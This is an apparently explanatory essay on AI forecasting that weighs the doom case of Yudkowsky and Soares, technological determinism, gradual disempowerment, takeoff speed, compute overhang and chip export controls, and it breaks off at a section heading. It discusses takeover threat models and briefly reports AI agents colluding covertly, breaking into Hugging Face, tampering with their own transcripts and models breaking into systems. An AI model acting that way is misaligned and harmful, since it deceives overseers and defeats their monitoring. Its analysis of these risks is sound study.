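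AI 2027 states that its slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is, so its two endings differ in luck as well as in the decision to slow down or carry on. Suppose that carrying on always ends in catastrophe, as it does in the story, and that slowing down gives researchers enough time to fix the problem with probability q. Slowing down then ends in catastrophe with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.3, the right decision still fails 70% of the time. The story shows one future for each decision, which is enough to explain how the decision might matter but not to estimate q.

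The story is also not evidence that there will be such a fork. The authors wrote the catastrophic ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful possibility. Writers who think the arrival of transformative AI already settles the outcome would give both branches the same ending, and others could make the result depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI. Anthropic could rerun the Mythos 5 incident many times and count what happened, whereas the authors could only decide what would happen and try to make it plausible. Evidence for a fork would have to come from outside the story, such as experiments in which equally capable systems behaved very differently after different training, or cases in which a developer stopped using a suspect model and repaired it.

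Since publication, the authors have mostly revised the scenario's timing. In 2025 they made the dates later, and in 2026 they made them earlier. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speedup METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. We can learn little about the split from this timing, because a decision like the committee's could go well or badly in 2027 or in 2031.

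Earlier dates make it harder to believe that the government would have a seat, as it does in the story, on the committee that decides whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 for its own research. None of the laws in the table clearly gives a public body power over such a decision, and the audits that Illinois requires will not begin until 2028.

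## Does arrival already settle the outcome?

AI 2027 has two endings because it assumes that people could still change the outcome after very capable AI arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think it would almost certainly be too late by then, because they expect nearly any route to superintelligence to end in human extinction. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, think physics and economic incentives have already fixed most of the future, and they expect it to be good. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the outcome is open, but they expect AI to change society over decades, with no single moment of arrival to separate the causes of transformative AI from the causes of its outcome.

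### Extinction by almost any route

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus (2025) reviews the argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds it unproven.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when or how AI would kill everyone. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their comparison with a strong chess engine. Nobody can predict the engine's moves, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes another example from the book, in which an ice cube falls into hot water. The path of each molecule is impossibly complicated, but the ice will melt. The book also tells a story in which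 an AI system called Sable takes over the world, though *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, warns that the story isn't a prediction. Each added detail makes a story less likely, but its ending can still be very likely if most other stories end the same way.

Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, reprints a summary of the argument by the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Its main premises are roughly these:

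1. Superintelligence is possible, and someone will eventually build it.
2. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they can't specify or check what a system values.
3. A system trained to be generally competent will acquire goals of its own, and these won't match human values.
4. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to get rid of humans, who might switch it off.
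5. People get only one try, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

Only the first premise is about arrival. The other four amount to a claim that the probability of extinction, given superintelligence built with present methods, is close to 1. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI.

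If that is right, anything that makes superintelligence more likely makes extinction more likely by nearly the same amount. Say that new chips raise the chance of superintelligence by some date from 50% to 70%:

| P(catastrophe given arrival) | Overall risk before | Overall risk after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2 points |
| 40% | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| 99% | 49.5% | 69.3% | 19.8 points |

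The first two rows use the ends of the 1% to 40% range that the philosopher William MacAskill gives for the risk of an AI takeover in a comment on Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In the last row, ordinary safety work looks almost useless. If the chance of arrival is 50%, doubling the chance of survival from 1% to 2% lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point, whereas halving a 40% risk would lower it by ten points.

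Chips are still only a probability-raising condition in all three rows. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for outcome-determining conditions, because their claim covers only superintelligence built with present methods. An AI system could transform society without being superintelligent. If 70% of futures with transformative AI go on to superintelligence built with present methods, and 99% of those end in extinction, this route contributes about 69 percentage points to P(catastrophe given arrival). The international halt they propose would reduce the 70%, even if it came after transformative AI had arrived.

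### Would people get only one try?

Critics have disputed several of the premises. Kraus doubts the third, which relies heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection gave humans a taste for sugar that now leads them to eat unhealthy food, and training an AI could have similar unintended effects. But developers can pause training, test the results and make changes, which no one could do with evolution. Kraus also doubts that a misaligned system would necessarily win. Laboratories and AI companies could tighten their security and use cheap AI models to monitor the more powerful ones for signs of a plot.

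Near-certainty depends most on the fifth premise, that people get only one try. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier argues that this premise assumes present systems are so different from a superintelligence that nobody can learn anything useful from them. If AI improves continuously, developers can make their mistakes on weaker systems first. MacAskill similarly argues that people would align a system slightly below human level, use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and so on.

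Harms replies that there would be only one try even if progress were slow. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people might have only one chance to deflect it. Their knowledge of spacecraft would be relevant, but they couldn't try again if they failed. Harms thinks current alignment research is similarly relevant but insufficient. The story of Sable doesn't depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence either. Collier later accepted that the review had overstated the role of an intelligence explosion, but still thought the story made sense only if the first AGI differed radically from earlier systems.

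Harms is right that slow progress doesn't make a fatal mistake reversible, but having one try doesn't mean that people will probably fail. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Such tests are sometimes enough. NASA's first Mars lander, Viking 1, worked in 1976, though the Soviet landers before it had crashed, missed the planet or gone silent soon after landing. Critics therefore deny a premise a little narrower than "one try", namely that what developers learn from systems too weak to take over won't apply well enough to the first system that could. Kraus says that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a sharp break between the two.

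Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the premise must be. Suppose MacAskill's method takes five steps, and a failure at any step is fatal. If each step works 95% of the time, all five will work about 77% of the time. If each works 80% of the time, that falls to 33%. For the chance of survival to be only 1%, each step would have to fail about 60% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, since people could recover from failures at the early steps. It is also too optimistic, because a flaw that nobody noticed in the first system could pass to all the others, and then five successful steps would be much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed.

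Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, thinks a gradual approach would help no more than giving alchemists ten years to make gold instead of one. He adds that trends in computing often hold for a few years and then break. MacAskill answers that current work may be insufficient, but nobody has shown how one could be so confident that it will be, even when near-human AI helps with it. MacAskill's position seems stronger, because Bensinger's points are good reasons to reject a 1% estimate of the risk but don't support one close to 99%.

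*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar crux between two scientists who hadn't debated each other. The study used language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests gave on Lex Fridman's podcast. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

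Evidence on these questions is hard to get. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, complain that the book offers little of it. The good behavior of current systems is weak evidence against the book because, as Harms points out, a system that clearly can't take over might avoid scheming just because it has nothing to gain. For example, if good behavior has a 90% probability when alignment is manageable and 80% when it is hopeless, observing it multiplies the odds that alignment is manageable by only 1.125.

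A better test would be one that researchers should fail if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. One team could plant a hidden goal in a model, and another team could try to find and remove it without knowing what it is. If the same technique kept working on several generations of more capable models, without needing repairs each time, that would count against the second and fifth premises, although it still wouldn't test a system that could win against humans.

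Events have already tested one part of the story. When Sable finishes its training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Yet its developer does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful AI laws, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers when Sable attacks computer systems. Kraus found this implausible. By the time AI did prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, several governments had laws on advanced AI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed break-ins by its own models, so Kraus was right that the world would be more alert than the one in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that none of these laws forbids building a superintelligence. AI hasn't taken over since the proof, but that is only weak evidence against them, because proving a theorem doesn't show that a system could defeat humanity if it tried.

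### Is the course of AI already set?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, are just as confident about the future but much more optimistic. *The future of AI is already written* argues that someone will inevitably create AI agents that fully replace human workers, because such agents will be far more useful than tools that only assist people, and that a company can either hasten this or leave it to others.

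The founders of Mechanize argue that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet both societies had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies. The founders also note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years after the necessary computing power became available. Countries have restricted nuclear energy, which has substitutes such as coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, despite international efforts to stop them. Drago quotes and disputes most of this evidence in *Technocalvinism*.

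Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. A shortage of draft animals doesn't fully explain this, because people can push carts. Governments and investors also supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. And if a technology arrives centuries late, a determinist can always say it was bound to come eventually, which makes determinism impossible to refute.

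These examples show that people can influence which technologies come first. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that nobody can hold back a technology with overwhelming advantages forever. But that claim means only that P(arrival) approaches 1 over time. To show that the outcome is also fixed, the founders of Mechanize would need to show that P(outcome given arrival) stays about the same whatever realistic choices people make. Though sympathetic to technological determinism, Keller observes in *Water Above the Ocean* that their essay argues at length that technology determines what societies are like, but gives only a paragraph and a half, with no evidence, to the claim that a highly automated world will be very good.

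Their example of nuclear weapons illustrates the gap. Several countries built the bomb, but none has used it in war since 1945. A forecaster in 1944 who correctly thought the bomb inevitable would still have known very little about whether a nuclear war would follow. They concede in the essay that it may be possible to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. If regulation can change how people use AI, it may well be one of the conditions that determine the outcome.

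If countries that could build a technology offering a huge military or economic advantage chose not to for several decades, that would count against determinism about arrival. The determinist would have to name the technology in advance, or Drago's complaint would apply. Determinism about the outcome would be less plausible if countries with the same AI systems and similar wealth adopted different policies and ended up with very different distributions of income and power.

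### When competition leaves little choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a more careful version of determinism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Historians who study one invention closely usually find people making choices, but the same history viewed over centuries and across many societies can look as if technology left people no choice. Dafoe argues that both descriptions can be accurate, and that military and economic competition explains how. A society can refuse a powerful technology, but its rivals may then outgrow or conquer it, so the societies that remain are mostly ones that adopted it.

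The same process could work among AI companies. Suppose two companies start at equal size, and one takes care and doubles in size each year while the other takes less care and triples. After five years the careful company has grown 32-fold and the other 243-fold, so the careful company's market share has fallen from half to about 12%. Nobody forced either company to act as it did, but the industry now looks as though this outcome was inevitable. If a law had required both to take the same care, and both had doubled each year, each would still have half the market.

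On Dafoe's account, P(outcome given arrival) depends little on what any one company or country decides, as long as competition is intense. It can depend a great deal on how intense the competition is and whether rivals can make binding agreements. If many rivals under strong pressure restrained themselves for a long time, to their own disadvantage and without anyone enforcing it, that would be evidence against his argument.

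*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes where such competition might lead. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they couldn't function without people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some power over both. As AI takes over more of this work, organizations that rely on people will lose ground to those that don't, and that power will weaken.

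The losses could also reinforce one another. A government that raises most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, and the companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Eventually people might be unable to get their influence back. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and nobody planned a coup.

This claim implies that, if transformative AI arrives, the probability that humans permanently lose influence could be high even if developers solve the technical problem of making AI systems obey. Someone who counts only takeovers and coups as catastrophes would miss this risk.

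The best objection is probably that people will have plenty of time to react. A gradual loss gives many warnings, and people who still have votes, property and obedient AI systems can use all three to defend their position, for example by taxing AI companies and sharing out the revenue. But the ability to react is one of the things people would be losing. Drago makes a related point about tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Companies have the strongest reason to build these tools while ordinary people are still powerful customers, and it may be too late after enough people have lost their jobs.

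The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the mechanism it describes is. Economists and political scientists could look for the mechanism in places where AI already does much of the work. It would count against the argument if households there kept their share of national income and governments still responded to voters about as much as before. A fall in households' share would be consistent with the argument, but could also have other causes, such as a change in tax policy.

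### No single moment of arrival

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism altogether. They argue that AI will change the economy and society over decades, and that people can and should remain in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications and adopting them, much as Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and social change.

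AI adoption is slow partly because mistakes can have serious consequences. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) gives two examples. AI that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has often failed in real hospitals. Self-driving cars took far longer than expected because drivers meet so many unusual situations, such as a box falling off the truck in front.

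Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the same view further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the effects more than capabilities will. They call many AI executives determinists, because those executives expect superintelligence to remove these limits. They also apply the term to some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities down. They disagree, too, with people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

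Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials would still take years. Suppose, for illustration, that a new drug needs five years of discovery and eight years of trials. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from 13 years to nine. If regulators also find a safe way to halve the length of trials, the total falls to five. They want people to ask how to shorten trials safely, instead of treating their length as fixed.

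On this view, P(outcome given arrival) is an average over many decisions that people haven't made yet. Suppose institutions have an even chance of reforming after very capable AI arrives, and the chance that the benefits are widely shared is 80% if they reform and 30% if they don't. The forecast for widely shared benefits is then 55%, but that number is little help in predicting what will happen, because most of the relevant decisions come after arrival.

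On this view, how a condition is classified also depends on what counts as arrival. If transformative AI arrives when some system has the necessary abilities, faster clinical trials come afterward and help determine who benefits. If it arrives only when society has changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution, faster trials help bring that change about, so they also raise the probability of arrival. This is a good reason to state the definition, but the distinction still holds, because a forecaster can assume arrival under either definition and then ask what determines the outcome.

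### How far does the comparison with electricity go?

The history of electricity shows how slowly a useful technology can change an economy. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David reports that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. At first, many owners just replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, after factories gave machines their own motors and engineers could arrange the machines in the order the work required.

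Electricity also shows that institutions can decide who benefits from a technology long after it arrives. In the early 1930s most homes in American cities had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did, because power companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered farms. The federal government then began lending money for rural lines, which brought electricity to millions of people and connected most farms within about two decades.

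There are several problems with applying this to AI. People can use a new AI model on computers they already own, whereas factories had to install motors and wiring. Reorganizing a company around AI may still take years, but AI might help with the redesign, which electric motors couldn't do. If it does that well, adoption could be much faster than it was for electricity. Prospect also objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity. Engineers could work out what a motor would do, but developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

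The most serious limit is that slow adoption may delay benefits more than it delays disasters. A drug company has to wait for regulators, but a terrorist or an AI system that had escaped human control would not. One company could also use a dangerous system for its own research while most of the economy had barely begun to use AI, so slow change in hospitals and law firms is weak evidence about the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

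Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that society should become more resilient, because they expect highly capable models to be widely available. They regard alignment as only one of many defenses. Better security in software and biology laboratories, for instance, would make attacks harder whether a person or an AI system carried them out. Such measures could reduce the risk considerably, but they would help less against a system that found weaknesses faster than people could repair them. It also isn't clear that institutions that take decades to adopt AI would defend themselves against it much faster.

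They also doubt that AI can yet do the open-ended research that a very fast takeoff would require. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on long, messy ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written. But they take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If reviewers began to accept such papers regularly, that would remove one reason to expect slow change.

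A new model's benchmark scores are a poor test of the view that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who had moved toward their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it, since it doesn't depend on capabilities leveling off. By the same reasoning, an impressive model doesn't refute it. Slow economic effects so far are also weak evidence for it, because Yudkowsky and Soares could expect the same before superintelligence.

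Evidence against the view would include hospitals, courts and factories reorganizing around AI within two or three years of its becoming able to do the work, instead of over decades. A catastrophe caused by a system its developer had never released would be stronger evidence, even if most businesses were adopting AI as slowly as factories once adopted electric motors.

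## Can one condition change both the chance of arrival and the outcome?

In the invented examples so far, a larger supply of chips made transformative AI more likely but left the odds of a catastrophe after arrival at one in five. In reality, a larger supply could also change those odds, because it affects when transformative AI arrives, how quickly it improves afterward and who controls it. Most of the conditions forecasters argue about probably affect both the chance of arrival and the outcome, though one effect may be much larger.

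### Earlier arrival

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 40% if transformative AI arrives in the first of two periods and 20% if it arrives in the second, because researchers will have had longer to work on safety. More chips raise the chance of arrival in each period but don't change either of these percentages.

| Chance of arrival in each period, if none before | P(arrival) | Share of arrivals in the first period | P(catastrophe given arrival) | P(catastrophe) |
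|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 59% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 71% | 34.3% | 28.8% |

In the first row, the chance of arrival is 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the second. The overall share of arrivals that end in catastrophe is therefore (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.21 × 0.2) / 0.51, or 31.8%. With more chips the share rises to 34.3%, because more of the arrivals fall in the dangerous first period. (In terms of hazard rates, the chips multiply both rates equally within a period, but the ratio between the rates differs from one period to the next.)

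These chips affect the outcome only by changing the date of arrival, so they are a mixed condition only if the forecaster lets that date move. Doubling the chance of arrival in each period adds only 2.5 points to the share of arrivals that end in catastrophe, and no number of chips could push that share above 40%. The overall chance of catastrophe rises by 12.6 points, of which about 10.5 come from additional arrivals and 2.1 from earlier ones.

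Earlier arrival is worse here only because the example assumes that arrival becomes safer over time. If the two figures were reversed, to 20% in the first period and 40% in the second, the same chips would lower the share from 28.2% to 25.7%. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz give reasons why later arrival might be worse. When they wrote, only a handful of companies led the field, all Western, and most publicly accepted that AI could be dangerous. A larger and more varied group might find it harder to cooperate on safety.

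### Chips and the speed of takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, focused on the period just before that, from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson guessed that the more advanced system would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. Human investment alone would close that gap in about eight years. When the model also let AI help with research on chips and algorithms, the time fell to five years. Across many simulations with different settings, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the simulations under ten months and another tenth over 12 years.

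The stock of chips affects this speed in two ways. First, a developer can train a larger system by using more of the chips that already exist. If the largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI chips, a developer could in principle run one 100 times larger without any new chips. That increase would cover two of the four factors of ten in Davidson's gap. In the simulations, takeoffs of less than a year mostly happened when developers rapidly expanded training in this way across a small gap, or when AI was already doing much of the research as the gap began to close.

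Second, the chips that train a system can later run copies of it. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) estimates that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, the world will by then have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of leading AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's present chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

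A fast takeoff could change the outcome because some defenses can't speed up as much as the threats. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that larger jumps between models would give society fewer chances to learn from systems of intermediate ability, and that a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors.

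People would also have fewer chances to notice problems if they did less of the research themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about 1,200 of its agents had coordinated over a makeshift message board when they were supposed to be working separately on security tests. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

Automation could also help with safety. Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up some safety research, and in cybersecurity both attacks and defenses might advance as quickly as AI. The net effect is uncertain, but vaccine production, legislation and international negotiations seem unlikely to speed up as much as AI research.

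### Can automated research keep accelerating?

Davidson's model let the chip supply grow during takeoff. More recent work asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips at all, purely through better software. Ord gives a standard version of the mathematics:

speed of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software and C is the stock of chips, so C × A is the amount of AI labor. λ is at most 1, and is smaller when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and δ is a constant. If λ is greater than β, growth is faster than exponential.

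The stock of chips doesn't appear in that condition, so in this model it affects how long the takeoff lasts but not whether research can accelerate itself. If λ is 0.5, four times as many chips make each stage happen twice as fast, so a two-year takeoff takes one year.

Researchers estimate the balance between λ and β from past progress by measuring how many times software efficiency doubled each time total research effort doubled. If the number is above one, an automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those figures held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

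In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that such models treat all research labor as interchangeable, so that enough first-year computer science students could replace one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that each chip does on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the automated workforce doesn't grow.

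Capability seems to be improving fast enough. Efficiency is very close to its threshold, because each doubling of research effort has produced about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Capability passed its threshold in 85% of simulations, efficiency passed in 56%, and both passed in 49%.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. Those estimates differ by a factor of ten on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

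The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs get larger. Nobody knows whether they do, but if they do, the supply of chips would help determine whether progress kept accelerating and how quickly.

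Ord identifies another limit, the time it takes to build each new generation of AI. A growth curve can't become vertical unless that time shrinks toward zero, and large training runs currently last three months or more. But society could still be unable to cope with four generations a year, each much better than the last.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is consistent with either an explosion that is just beginning or a feedback loop that will soon fade. Several further doublings in speed, without a matching increase in chips, would be much stronger evidence of an explosion.

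### Would slower chip growth be safer?

If companies make fewer chips, transformative AI will probably arrive later. There will also be fewer chips to run it on when it arrives, so takeoff should be slower. In the equation above, again with λ at 0.5, having a quarter as many chips would lengthen a two-year takeoff to four years. Anyone who thinks more time makes AI safer therefore has two separate reasons to want slower growth.

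The best-known objection is that a slowdown could let chips accumulate. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that early arrival followed by a slow takeoff might be the safest combination, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning a stock of chips that developers could suddenly start using. If a government banned larger training runs while factories kept making chips, an overhang would build up, and capabilities might jump when the ban ended.

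Hadshar and Lintz set out the strongest version of this argument they could, though neither fully accepts it. They grant that a late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would be safer than an early one, but argue that a late arrival is likely to come with a faster takeoff. They also argue that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because safety researchers could study very powerful systems directly and governments often regulate only after they see a problem.

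An example shows how much depends on that last claim. Suppose a three-year ban on larger training runs delays the start of takeoff by 36 months, and takeoff would last 24 months without the ban. The stock of chips doubles every year, so it is eight times as large by the end of the ban, and with λ at 0.5 takeoff lasts only 8.5 months. The ban adds 36 months before takeoff but shortens takeoff by 15.5 months. It is still worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is more valuable than about 2.3 months beforehand.

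If the delay came from making fewer chips, it might not make takeoff faster. If the stock of chips stayed the same size, takeoff would still take 24 months, apart from the effect of any software improvements in the meantime. So the overhang argument is mainly an objection to limiting training while chips pile up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* makes a similar point, calling the general claim that slowing AI leads to faster progress later "far too strong" because it doesn't apply to policies such as raising the cost of compute.

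Even a limit on training causes a jump only if it ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and they can then catch up to where they would have been. AI Impacts doubts that they would catch up completely. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next one ten times larger, and a company that hasn't released better systems will have less revenue and attract fewer researchers. A government could also avoid a jump by raising the limit gradually.

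International limits sometimes break down. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* discusses the treaties that restricted the size of navies between the two world wars. Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan left when the limits began to constrain it. An AI treaty could also end suddenly, but one example is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the overhang argument for a different reason. Even if the first very capable system needed a large fraction of the world's chips, it might soon discover algorithms that let the same chips run a thousand systems like it. Keeping all the chips busy therefore wouldn't guarantee gradual change. They also note that Altman used the argument and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. The argument implies that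 more chips make takeoff faster, so it can't justify building more of them, though this doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

In Davidson's model, early arrival can go with either a fast or a slow takeoff, depending on why AI arrives early. If AGI is easier to build than expected, the gap between partial and full automation is probably small, so takeoff will be fast. When Davidson lowered the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations, the chance of a takeoff lasting under three years rose from about 50% to 70%. But for a given level of difficulty, a slow takeoff brings AGI closer, because AI starts helping with research sooner. Making takeoff two years shorter in the model delayed full automation by three years.

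*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people should normally expect the direct effect of a slowdown to outweigh a side effect like the overhang, unless they have examined the details and found otherwise. That seems right for chip production, where the direct effect and the effect on takeoff speed work in the same direction. The case for a temporary ban on training is weaker because the ban's value depends on how it ends.

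### Who owns the chips

One company could own all of the world's AI chips, or several companies or countries could divide the same number among themselves. Who owns the chips might affect both when transformative AI arrives and the balance of power.

Suppose four companies each have a quarter of the chips and share none of their research. With λ at 0.5, each makes progress half as fast as a single company with all the chips would. Concentrating the chips in one company therefore makes AI improve faster and gives that company control over the result. In practice the difference in speed would be smaller, since companies learn from one another's products and publications. Competition may also lead them to buy more chips in total.

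Faster progress makes any lead more important. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of today's progress. Ord warns that this could produce a winner-takes-all contest. Chan and colleagues argue that the institutions that limit power, such as courts, legislatures and rival states, work only while nobody can vastly outthink the others. The danger could be smaller if others quickly copied the leader's methods.

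Governments can change who has the chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has revised the rules several times. The effect of such controls on the date of arrival depends on what happens to the chips that the other country can't buy. Here are three invented cases, with research speeds calculated as before:

| | Country A's chips | Country B's chips | A's research speed | B's research speed |
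|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| A buys the chips that B can't | 80 | 20 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Nobody makes the chips that B can't buy | 50 | 20 | 1 | 0.63 |

Both kinds of control give country A a lead. If A buys the extra chips, its research also speeds up and transformative AI probably arrives sooner. If nobody makes them, A's research goes no faster than before, so the controls mainly affect who is ahead when transformative AI arrives. Whether A's lead makes a good outcome more likely depends on what A does with it, which is also why scenarios in which one actor controls AGI development can turn out so differently.

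Rules that apply only at home have the opposite effect on the balance between countries. AI Impacts notes that a limit on training in one country helps developers everywhere else, and that a very strict American limit could quickly make American companies irrelevant. A government that wants to slow AI without falling behind therefore has reason to combine domestic limits with export controls, or seek an agreement that covers its rivals.

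The concentration of the chip supply affects both when transformative AI arrives and how power is distributed. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could delay transformative AI everywhere. The concentration also gives a few governments unusual power to decide who gets chips.

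Export controls on chips matter most if takeoff is fast, because a country without enough chips can't make up the shortage quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that one of Meta's largest planned data centers has a lead time of four to five years. If takeoff lasts 18 months, the countries and companies that own the chips at the start will own most of them at the end. If it lasts ten years, a country excluded by export controls has both a reason and enough time to build its own chip industry.

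A large lead can also be dangerous for the country that has it. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who expect to fall permanently behind might threaten or carry out a preemptive attack. An attack on data centers or chip factories would delay the arrival of AI but could start a catastrophic war.

### Forecasts that affect what they predict

A forecast can also be a mixed condition. Sarma and colleagues point out that predictions of early AGI attract money and talent, and signal to governments that they should act soon, while predictions of slow progress may discourage investment or make people complacent. Their historical example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Chip companies began to plan around it because they expected to lose business if they fell behind. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling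 prophecy".

Suppose transformative AI would have a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody published a forecast, and every ten points of published probability attract enough investment to add three points to the true chance. Publishing a forecast of 30% would then raise the true chance to 39%, making the forecast too low. The only accurate forecast is about 43%, because 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.43 is about 0.43.

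Suppose the forecast also alarms legislators, and the laws they pass lower the chance by two percentage points for every ten in the published forecast. The consistent forecast then falls to about 33%. If the laws lowered the chance by three points instead, they would cancel the effect of the investment and the chance would stay at 30%. The forecast could still have a large effect on the outcome, for example if the laws required audits that caught a dangerous system.

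The numbers are invented, and it is hard to say which response is stronger in reality. That probably depends on what the forecast predicts. AI Impacts observes that the promise of greater capabilities attracts investment and researchers, but that frightening capabilities may lead companies or governments to hold development back. A forecast that gives only an early date may therefore mostly speed development up, while one that also describes a takeover may partly encourage caution. If that caution delays development, the predicted date will look wrong.

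### Separating effects instead of conditions

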